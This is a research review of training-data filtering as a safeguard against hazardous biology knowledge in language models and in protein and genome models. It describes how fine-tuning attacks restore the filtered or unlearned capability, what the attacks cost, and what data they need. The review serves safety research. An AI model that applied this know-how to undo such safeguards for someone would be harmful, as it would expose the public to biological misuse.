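capability an attacker can restore with a given budget ≥ the most that any tested attack restored with that budget

cost of full recovery ≤ cost of the cheapest attack that achieved it

If an attack fails, someone with better data or training settings might still succeed on the same budget. Tamirisa and colleagues designed a method called TAR to resist tampering, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, two later studies found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. A claim that a model "resists" a certain number of fine-tuning steps therefore applies only to the attacks that researchers tried.

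Fine-tuning attacks are also useful to developers who keep their weights private. If a model still cannot do a task after many different attempts to fine-tune it for that task, this is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a low test score without fine-tuning.

### The attacks on the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the biology papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark. They went through the papers twice, in about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In two runs they adjusted all the model's weights, and in two they trained only small added sets of weights, which needs less memory.

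The filtered models improved slowly, and the team describes them as resistant up to the end of the attack. Post-training safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps, so the team claims a more than tenfold improvement. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may have made it slightly more resistant.

The team also says that its models withstood more fine-tuning than any earlier study had used to try to recover dual-use biology knowledge from a language model with at least a billion parameters. The attack ran for more than three times as many steps as the longest of the ten earlier ones and processed at least 2.5 times as many examples as any of them (160,000 against at most 64,000). OpenAI reported extensive attacks on its own open-weight models at about the same time, but did not publish how large the attacks were.

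The attack was small in absolute terms. It used one token of attack data for every 1,800 tokens of pretraining data. At about six operations per parameter per token, one run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a twentieth of the compute needed to build and run the team's most compute-intensive filter. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

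The fine-tuning data, however, suited the attacker unusually well, because the benchmark's questions came from the same collection of papers. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on 80,000 documents that their classifier had scored as most hazardous and removed from the annealing data. After 150 million tokens, these documents had raised the hazard scores less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, especially on the cloze test, where the model doesn't see the answer options. The team expects that the difference would shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which papers contained the answers they needed, so the attack with the WMDP papers may overstate what the same amount of less carefully chosen text could do.

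Another experiment suggests that multiple-choice scores can be misleading. The team searched for a change to the models' internal activity that would make them answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. It worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when they could see the options, but not on the cloze test. Thirty-two questions contain too little biology to explain the gain, and the team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options. Some of the gains from fine-tuning could come from the same tricks, so the cloze test probably better shows whether an attack has restored knowledge.

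### Filtering against unlearning

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the target text towards a random direction. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each one predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For each safeguard they used the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) that got there fastest, so none of them looks durable just because the attack on it was badly tuned. Taking the number of tokens needed to undo RMU as 1, the results were:

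| Safeguard | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Masking the loss on medical tokens | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder | 13 |

This order fits the explanation that filtered models lack medical knowledge. The document filter let through many documents with some medical content, so the model trained on them had less to relearn. Loss masking left the medical words in the model's input, so the model could still learn something from them. Replacement left almost no medical content to learn from.

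However, a factor of 1.5 for document filtering is far below the factor of more than ten in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Some of the difference may come from the leaky filter, and the two teams also compared filtering with different post-training methods. Counting tokens until full recovery probably contributes as well, because it hides early progress. Before the attack, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker who would settle for partial recovery could get it from the RMU model very quickly.

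Matching the unfiltered model's loss may also be easier than recovering its knowledge. Rathi and Radford used medical papers for both the fine-tuning and the test, so a model could lower its loss partly by learning how such papers are written. A narrow weapons topic also has a much smaller literature than medicine, so an attacker would need fewer tokens to cover it, though they might have more trouble finding them.

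Roland and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker. They fine-tuned each model on 512 sequences from every domain it was supposed to lack. This came to about half a million tokens per domain, which is roughly 80 research papers, or a little over 1% of the text the filter had withheld on each subject. For each domain, they kept the version of the model that predicted the domain's text best during fine-tuning.

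In models with 800 million parameters, fine-tuning on this small sample reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when it reads text from the target domain. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better, as did models trained with GRAM, the team's own method, after the researchers switched off the relevant modules. Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt had also produced a low compute ratio on the removed domains, so a developer who skipped the fine-tuning test could have mistaken its effect for real removal.

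Roland and colleagues say that the sample represents an attacker with limited means, and that even filtered models would probably recover some of the knowledge with much more data or computing power. Their experiment complements O'Brien and colleagues' larger attack by showing that filtering has an advantage over unlearning when the attacker has only a handful of papers, which may be the more realistic case for a subject kept largely secret.

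### What an attack costs

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this attack costs 50 dollars. They start from a reported 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors for all four fine-tuning runs, and calculate that one run adjusting all the weights took close to 10 processor-hours, at 5 dollars each. They put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under 100 dollars. Pretraining one of the models took about 1,500 times as many processor-hours, on slightly older processors.

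The two papers describe the result of the attack differently. O'Brien and colleagues say filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues say recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. If the first description is more accurate, the $50 attack recovered only part of the performance and a full recovery would cost more, but a run 20 times as long would still cost only about $1,000. Maiwald and colleagues, who also restored filtered knowledge in protein models for less than $80, think it plausible that cheaper kinds of attack exist.

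Their estimate leaves out the cost of data, which could easily exceed the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make, and infer that a good fine-tuning dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need significant expert input.

That inference could be wrong in either direction. The 200,000 dollars also paid for the benchmark's questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from a public database of biomedical literature. An attacker's collection also doesn't need to be as clean as a scientific benchmark. But WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous text. Someone collecting the hazardous text itself would need to recognise it, judge whether it was accurate and perhaps obtain documents that are not online.

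O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of a fine-tuning attack. Researchers could study this with a harmless subject by holding the number of training steps constant while varying the number and quality of the papers. If 100 papers chosen by a beginner worked nearly as well as 20,000 chosen by experts, the need for data would also be a weak barrier.

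### Which attackers filtering stops

Filtering helps most against someone who can fine-tune a model but does not have the hazardous literature. Such a person could defeat circuit breaking by fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, but this would not give a filtered model the hazardous knowledge. Many hobbyists who modify open-weight models are probably in this position.

Someone who has the papers but lacks the skill to fine-tune a language model could not restore the knowledge in the weights, though they could still put the papers in the prompt one at a time. Maiwald and colleagues write that some actors may "currently" lack this skill. Lack of skill will probably be the first barrier to weaken, because fine-tuning software keeps getting easier to use and coding assistants can do much of the work.

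Filtering does not stop a group that has both the data and the skill, such as a state programme or a well-funded team that includes a biologist and a programmer. It delays them somewhat and adds a small expense. They may also have less use for the model, since people who can select and check the right papers already understand much of their content.

Anyone who restores the missing knowledge in an open-weight model can also publish the new weights, and people without the data or skill to restore it themselves can then download them. Filtering therefore protects against less capable attackers only until someone publishes such weights.

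## Judging whether filtering will hold for larger and better-generalising models

Every filtering experiment with a published model size has used a model far smaller than the ones that might give an attacker serious help. Researchers have twice trained filtered text models at a range of sizes, and both times the larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. That is encouraging, but the trend could stop or reverse for several reasons.

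### Reading a slowdown off a loss curve

Rathi and Radford trained one series of models on unfiltered text and one for each kind of filter. They plotted loss on medical papers against training compute, using logarithmic scales for both. Each series falls roughly along a straight line on such a plot, so loss is approximately a power of compute, C:

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)

filtered loss = B × C^(−β)

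The exponent was smaller for the filtered models (β is less than α), which means that extra compute improved them less. To get the slowdown, the researchers took a filtered model's loss, found how much compute an unfiltered model needed to reach it, and compared the two amounts. With the formulas above, this gives:

slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is less than α, the slowdown keeps growing as compute increases. Here is an invented example with A = 4, α = 0.05, B = 4.2 and β = 0.025, where one unit of compute trains the smallest model:

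| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Compute an unfiltered model needs for the filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.97 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.74 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.53 | 12 | 84 |

The filtered models in this example still improve as they grow. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute predicts the target text slightly better than an unfiltered model trained with 10 units. If models became dangerous at a loss of 3.18, the unfiltered series would reach that loss with 100 units and the filtered series with about 70,000.

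The filter would therefore delay the danger until developers used 700 times as much compute. If they increased their training compute fourfold every year, that would take between four and five years. A filter can cause a growing slowdown and still only delay the danger, although a few years' delay could matter a lot.

### What the two series found

Rathi and Radford measured the slowdowns of over 7,000-fold for replacing medical tokens and about 30-fold for removing whole documents on their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

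The second comparison is shaky, though the direction of the trend is more certain than the exact figure. The series started at 61 million parameters, and its smallest and largest models differ in compute by a factor of only about 890, so a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to require extending the unfiltered curve beyond the trained models. The paper's list of architectures also includes a 13-million-parameter model, which would fix this if it was part of the unfiltered series.

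Roland and colleagues covered a wider range, training models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with about a 10,000-fold difference in compute. Their filtered models trained on general text and virology but not on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell on the three excluded domains and stayed fairly steady on general text and virology. The team trained three models at each of the smaller sizes, but only one at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion.

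This series used perfect labels, so it doesn't show whether detection errors matter more in larger models. It also doesn't show what happens when developers remove biology, because virology was the specialised domain the models kept.

Larger filtered models also regained less capability from fine-tuning in Roland and colleagues' tests, but this was partly because the attack stayed the same size. It always used half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the text withheld from the smallest model in each domain but only 0.2% of the text withheld from the largest. Rathi and Radford instead fine-tuned each model until it matched its unfiltered counterpart. The fine-tuning needed, as a share of pretraining compute, fell as models grew. It fell faster for the unlearning method RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU increased with model size.

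### Why the gap might widen

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculative. A small model that trains on nuclear physics papers mostly learns general things from them, such as grammar and how sentences fit together. It could learn these from other text, so withholding the papers has little effect on it. A larger model has already learned most of this and improves more by learning physics, which is harder to learn from other text.

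If this is right, the gap depends on how much the unfiltered model can still learn from the specialised text. In both series, larger models were trained on more of that text. Roland and colleagues kept the four specialised domains at 1% of the general text, so each domain grew from about 2.4 million tokens for the smallest models to nearly 250 million for the largest. As their models grew, Rathi and Radford also drew more medical text from the same corpus.

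The literature on a narrow weapons topic doesn't grow when a developer trains a larger model. Once the corpus contains all the relevant papers, more web text mostly adds other subjects and more copies of those papers. The unfiltered model's gains from the specialised papers would then level off, while the filtered model might keep improving through general science. The gap between the two models could stop growing or even shrink, but neither series tested this.

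### When models need fewer examples

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could be U-shaped. As models get larger, filtered models could first fall further behind unfiltered ones and then catch up, because more capable models might learn from a few hazardous documents that the filter missed. A few examples in a prompt might also let them catch up.

The number of times a model has to see a fact before learning it determines how good the filter must be. If a model needs e exposures and the fact appears in n documents, then on average the filter has to catch more than this share of them:

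recall needed = 1 − (e ÷ n)

A filter with 95% recall stops a model from learning facts that appear in fewer than 200 documents if the model needs ten exposures to learn a fact. If a later model needs only two, that limit falls to 40 documents. To keep it at 200, the developer would have to raise recall to 99%, which would be difficult to achieve and even more difficult to verify.

Larger models make better use of limited text, which is why Rathi and Radford think they could withstand an overaggressive filter. The same ability would help the models learn from hazardous text that the filter missed.

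However, their results give some reason to doubt that leaks quickly undo a filter. More than half of all documents contained some medical text and still passed their document filter. Although this leakage reduced the filter's effect, the slowdown from document filtering still grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. But a model could learn a few specific facts without much change in its average loss across medicine, and for weapons a few facts might be enough.

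### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also infer a missing fact from individually harmless documents. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when the clues are in the training data rather than the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

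This is a problem for filtering because no single document in that dataset contained the answer, so a filter that scored documents one at a time would have had nothing to remove. But the task was unusually favourable to the model, which had many consistent clues and already knew a lot about Paris. Someone trying to obtain a removed laboratory finding would need the model to produce a fact it had never learned in any form, possibly from very few clues.

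Rathi and Radford's filtered models show how partial such inference can be. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers were less accurate for small token-filtered models than for unfiltered ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In a separate test with 61-million-parameter models, the token-filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suspect that filtered models mainly learn to tell the kinds of text they trained on from the kinds they didn't, which takes very little medical knowledge.

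Models that reason at length before answering can try several hypotheses, check them against known principles and discard the ones that fail. The people who first developed each existing weapon had no document describing it, so a sufficiently capable model could presumably work one out too. But those people relied on experiments, often over many years. Reasoning can probably replace more of those experiments in chemistry than in biology, because general principles predict more in chemistry.

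Both series measured loss, which reflects only a model's immediate predictions, so neither tested this kind of reasoning. Rathi and Radford tested question answering only on their largest models, so their results don't show how it changes with model size. Roland and colleagues also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, affects the separation between what the model knows and what it doesn't know.

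### Agents and Anthropic's doubts

An agent with a search tool may not need to remember or derive the missing fact, because it can look it up. If it also has access to a laboratory or a computer, it can run tests. The retrieval experiments with filtered models covered only the easiest case, in which the right passage was already in the prompt.

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, gives this as one reason the company decided that filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. According to Wei, removing only very specific information had a relatively small effect on the models' capabilities in these fields. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He expects the problem to get worse as models do more of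 their own research. Anthropic prefers to block dangerous conversations with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, replied that this was useful testimony but too little to settle the question. He asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from neighbouring fields, and whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He wrote that in his team's work, replacing the flagged documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

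The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien's team removed a broad range of biology, while Wei's clearest negative result concerns narrow filtering. His account also fits Anthropic's published experiment, in which Chen and colleagues removed only a third of the model's above-chance performance on hazardous questions. A 7-billion-parameter model can also lose most of what it knows about a subject even if it could never have helped much with it. Wei's account may be the better guide to large models, but he gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how small the effect was or how hard Anthropic tried to increase it.

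Part of the disagreement is about which models need protecting. A critic can argue that even with a perfect filter, an agent could find the missing text online, so the developer needs monitoring anyway, and good monitoring makes the filter unnecessary. This argument has some force for closed models, but monitoring can fail, and then it helps if the model knows less. The argument doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can switch off the monitoring. O'Brien made a similar point and, like Rathi and Radford, suggested that developers of closed models could offer a fuller version to vetted users.

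O'Brien has since become more worried about agents. *Deep Ignorance* argued that a model adds little for an attacker who can already search for the relevant text. In a short forum post from autumn 2026 (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*), he called this a mistake that came from thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. He says that although he knows how to code, he still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate his experiments. His example is machine-learning research, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons. But it weakens the claim that the model is unimportant when the text is public, and it implies that a filtered model with a search tool could still save an attacker a lot of work.

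### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that filtering "works better at scale" could mean that larger filtered models:

- recall fewer of the removed facts than unfiltered models of the same size;
- are also less able to work out those facts;
- give less help to someone attempting a real project.

The scaling results mainly support the claim about recall, and only indirectly, because the researchers measured how well models predict text instead of asking them for facts. The results also reflect some inference, since a model that could easily infer the missing material would probably predict it better, but they don't cover inference that takes many steps of reasoning. They provide almost no evidence about real-world help, which also depends on tools, the user's skill and how much of the work requires the missing facts.

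Each claim could be true while the next is false. A filtered model might be unable to recall a synthesis but able to design one. It might also be unable to do either but still help an attacker find papers, plan purchases and interpret failed experiments.

Even for recall, applying these results to current models requires a large extrapolation. Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 13,000 times as many, for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. That factor is larger than the ratio between the most and least compute used in the series. The leading models of 2026 probably used even more, although their developers seldom publish the figures. The *Deep Ignorance* models used several times as much compute as the 5-billion-parameter model,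 but they were all the same size and so can't show a trend across sizes.

Roland and colleagues say they have not verified whether their trends continue at the scale of leading models. Their results are therefore a reason to test larger models, but give little assurance about those models until those tests are done.

### An experiment that could settle more of it

A better scaling experiment would withhold the same literature at every model size. Researchers could extend the idea of withholding text about one family of dyes by training matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at five or six sizes, up to at least tens of billions of parameters. They would then train both models in each pair to reason at length, since testing only models that answer immediately would miss much of the risk.

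Before testing, chemists would sort the questions into those a specialist could answer from general principles and those that require a measurement reported only in the withheld papers. The models would answer each set immediately, then after extended reasoning, then with a search tool that could not find the withheld papers. At each model size, the researchers would divide the filtered twin's above-chance score by the unfiltered twin's.

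If this share rose with model size on the questions about general principles but stayed near zero on the measurements, filtering would remain useful for rare experimental findings but become less useful for knowledge that models can derive. If the share rose on both, the researchers would need to look for leaks or unexpected clues in the remaining text. If it stayed low on both, even after extended reasoning, that would be strong evidence against the main worry about better-generalising models.

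The same training runs could measure how many documents must contain a fact before a model of each size learns it. The researchers would put some of the withheld facts back into the corpus, each in one, three, ten or thirty documents. Developers could use the results to estimate the recall that a filter for a larger model would need.

Researchers would still have to run the trials with novices, at two or more model sizes, to measure how much the models help people in practice. If the benefit of filtering disappeared in larger models when novices could search the withheld papers, filtering would no longer do much to protect the public, even though the models themselves would still lack the withheld knowledge.

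The main obstacle is the cost of training pairs of large models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power, and might not be able to start before the second half of 2026. The large AI companies could afford such a study. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that they "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

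## Excluding pathogen data from protein and genome models

Training a filtered and an unfiltered model for comparison is much cheaper with specialised biology models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences, than with language models. The widely used biology models are small, so a university or government group can afford to train them at several sizes. Developers also tend to publish the weights, so anyone can fine-tune these models on the data the developers left out.

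### What the models learn from

Biologists write a protein as a string of amino acids in a 20-letter alphabet, and DNA as a string of nucleotides in a four-letter one. Training a model on these strings works much as it does on text. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, is trained to predict the next nucleotide. According to a review, *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters, was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides and can process a million of them at once. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, is trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from those on both sides.

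The predictions are useful because of evolution. Mutations that break a protein tend to die out, so a model that has trained on many related proteins gives damaging changes a low probability. To score a mutation, researchers hide its position and compare two of the model's probabilities:

mutation score = log(probability of the new amino acid) − log(probability of the original)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 and the new one 0.02, the score is −3.0, and the mutation is probably harmful. A new amino acid with a probability of 0.3 would score −0.3.

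Biologists use such scores to look for mutations that cause disease and to choose which versions of a protein to make in the laboratory. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post about the model's first year, describes applications to Alzheimer's disease and the genetics of farm animals. The developers also fine-tuned Evo 2 to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. The New York Times (2026) reports that the viruses the institute designed this way are no threat to people, because they all resemble a natural virus that can infect only bacteria. The concern is that a model with similar capabilities for human viruses could help someone make such a virus more dangerous.

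### Filtering by label

Hazardous data is much easier to find in a sequence database than in text, because each entry usually names its source organism, and a public taxonomy shows how that organism is classified. A developer can remove all known viruses by deleting every entry under the taxonomy's virus branch, without a classifier or a threshold.

Maiwald and colleagues built their filters this way, with a second database that lists each virus's hosts. They also used the Australia Group's export-control list and the US select-agent list to define "pathogens of concern". They had to correct a few labels by hand because nine entries on the control lists had no automatic match in the taxonomy, one match was wrong, and three hantaviruses that cause human disease had no human host on record.

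However, a label gives only a sequence's origin, and organisms with different labels can have homologues, which are similar proteins descended from a common ancestor. Some viruses acquired genes from their hosts, and retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, insert their genes into the host's DNA, where remnants can persist for millions of years. When Maiwald and colleagues searched their corpus for non-viral proteins that matched a viral one at 30% or more of their amino acids, they found about 1.9 million, more than four times the number of viral proteins.

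A model can also learn about one virus from data on related viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species. The model soon predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they left out a whole genus instead, the model's predictions for that genus improved much less. Perplexity fell by about 20% in one virus family and did not fall significantly in another. This suggests that a filter has to remove whole groups of related viruses, since removing a single species would have little effect.

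### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2's developers excluded genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data but kept those of bacteriophages, which made the phage design work possible. Arc Institute reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions for human viruses. When its researchers tested whether the model could generate proteins of pathogenic viruses, the results were "effectively random".

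Wei and colleagues used rank correlation to compare the model's mutation scores with laboratory measurements on human viruses. This measure is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The 7-billion-parameter model's average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.034, so its scores were almost useless for these viruses. It is unknown how much of this weakness the filter caused, because there was no otherwise identical model trained without the filter to compare it with.

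ESM3-open, a protein design model, had a broader filter. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, it was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, and its developers removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on the US select-agent list. They also filtered harmful keywords out of the component that describes what a protein does. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary of the developers' results, the model lost substantial accuracy on viral mutations but little on others.

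### Twin protein models at five sizes

To find out how the effect of filtering changes with model size, Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The corpus had almost 50 million proteins, each representing a cluster of similar ones, and every model trained on about 315 billion tokens (one token per amino acid). Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did:

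| Filter | What it removed | Proteins removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and their homologues | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team measured how well each model predicted hidden amino acids and how well its mutation scores matched 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. They also tested whether the model's internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

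They give prediction loss in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. A model that guesses evenly among 20 amino acids has a loss of 3.0 nats. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the probability that the model typically gives the correct amino acid falls by about 10%. These are the effects of the tier 1 filter on viral proteins:

| Parameters | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
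|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Only the two largest models had a statistically significant drop in rank correlation. On the folding test, the filter lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and folding accuracy rose slightly for the largest models.

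As in the text experiments, the gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with the tier 1 filter. On non-viral mutations, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

Removing the homologues as well made almost no difference to the smallest models but added another 0.086 nats to the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on viral proteins. So models can learn about viral proteins from related ones, and the larger models learned more this way. Broader filters still had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much.

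The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, using a single random seed (the starting point for the weights). Their statistical tests therefore cover variation between proteins but not between training runs. Repeating the training could change the individual figures, though the steady increase in loss across five sizes is unlikely to be chance. They also trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so they may have underestimated it.

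### An effect centred on retroviruses

Retroviruses, a single viral family, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model with the tier 1 filter, although they made up less than 3% of the proteins the filter removed. They also made up 18% of the viral test proteins, which raised the average increase. These figures imply that the loss rose by roughly 0.75 nats on retroviral proteins and about 0.05 nats on other viral proteins.

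The mutation tests had a similar pattern. Rank correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retroviral tests and by 0.018 on the nine influenza-family tests. It fell by 0.294 for the family that includes dengue and Zika, but there were only three of these tests, so the true effect could be zero.

This is probably because the unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins much better than those of any other virus family. ESM-2 models are poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models, so for most virus families filtering had little ability to remove. The average drop of 0.124 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of filtering on most dangerous viruses. Filtering might have a much larger effect on influenza in a model that would otherwise predict influenza proteins well.

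### What recovery cost

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They tested the models at intervals, so each result is a range. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Matching the unfiltered model on mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $23.

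At 650 million parameters, recovery also raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This was more than filtering had changed it, but far less than the 0.36 to 0.44 nats by which recovery lowered loss on viral proteins.

Larger models needed more compute and apparently also a larger share of their original training tokens. Based on the reported figures, the share was about 0.1% at 150 million parameters, 0.3% at 650 million, and between 0.25% and 0.42% at 3 billion, so it is unclear whether the share kept growing beyond 650 million. In Rathi and Radford's text models, the share fell with size. The difference may be partly because their larger models trained on more text, while every protein model trained on the same number of tokens.

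Fine-tuning the largest tier 0 model on harmless data (laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins) also closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral mutation tests, and 33% on a second set that had no overlap with the fine-tuning data. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered one remained behind. By contrast, in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with text, fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles restored none of the lost capability.

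A full recovery costs close to the 50 dollars estimated for the text model, but the data is much easier to get. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, with the same labels that made them easy to filter out. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, likewise concludes that exclusion slows or deters attackers without blocking them. It adds that language models can help people undo such safeguards.

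### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Results for Evo 2 are less clear. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and testing it on 12 others. The first version of the paper, which was revised in March 2026, reports only a small improvement on those 12. Median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55, where random guessing among four nucleotides would give 4. A control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On the 110 training genomes, perplexity fell to 2.16, so most of what the model learned was specific to those genomes.

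The team also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 evade antibodies. Neither the original training data nor the fine-tuning data included this virus. Scores give the chance that a random escape mutation is ranked above a random other mutation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original model and the control both scored about 0.5, and the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. A specialised program scored 0.8, though Black and colleagues point out that one fine-tuned genome model might handle many tasks. Their hardware also limited the model to 4,096 nucleotides at a time instead of a million, which may have reduced its performance.

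Wei and colleagues used more data and got a larger effect. After about 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning, Evo 2's average rank correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of the original ESM-2, which trained on viral proteins. They also found useful information about viral mutations in Evo 2's internal activity before fine-tuning. The model had presumably learned some of this from the DNA of other organisms, which no virus filter would remove.

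### Controlling the data

If attackers can undo a filter with public data, one response is to stop the most sensitive data from becoming public. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a recent conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a system with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL):

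| Level | Type of data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data linking animal viruses to traits such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Data linking human viruses to traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion | Users with approval for a particular use |
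| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

Data about traits is at the higher levels because it is hard to predict how a virus will behave in a person from its genome alone. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore assume that a model needs experimental results to learn to predict this well. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise from sequences to traits.

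The protein experiments offer some support for controlling data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter models got worse mainly at those families. A model that never had a family's data therefore could not easily make up for it with data from others. (Maiwald is also an author of the proposal and of the Evo 2 study by Black and colleagues, so these are not three independent groups.)

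However, the proposed rules cover only newly created data, so they would not have prevented any of the recoveries described above, which used existing public sequences. They could do more to limit access to future experimental results, which take money and expertise to produce.

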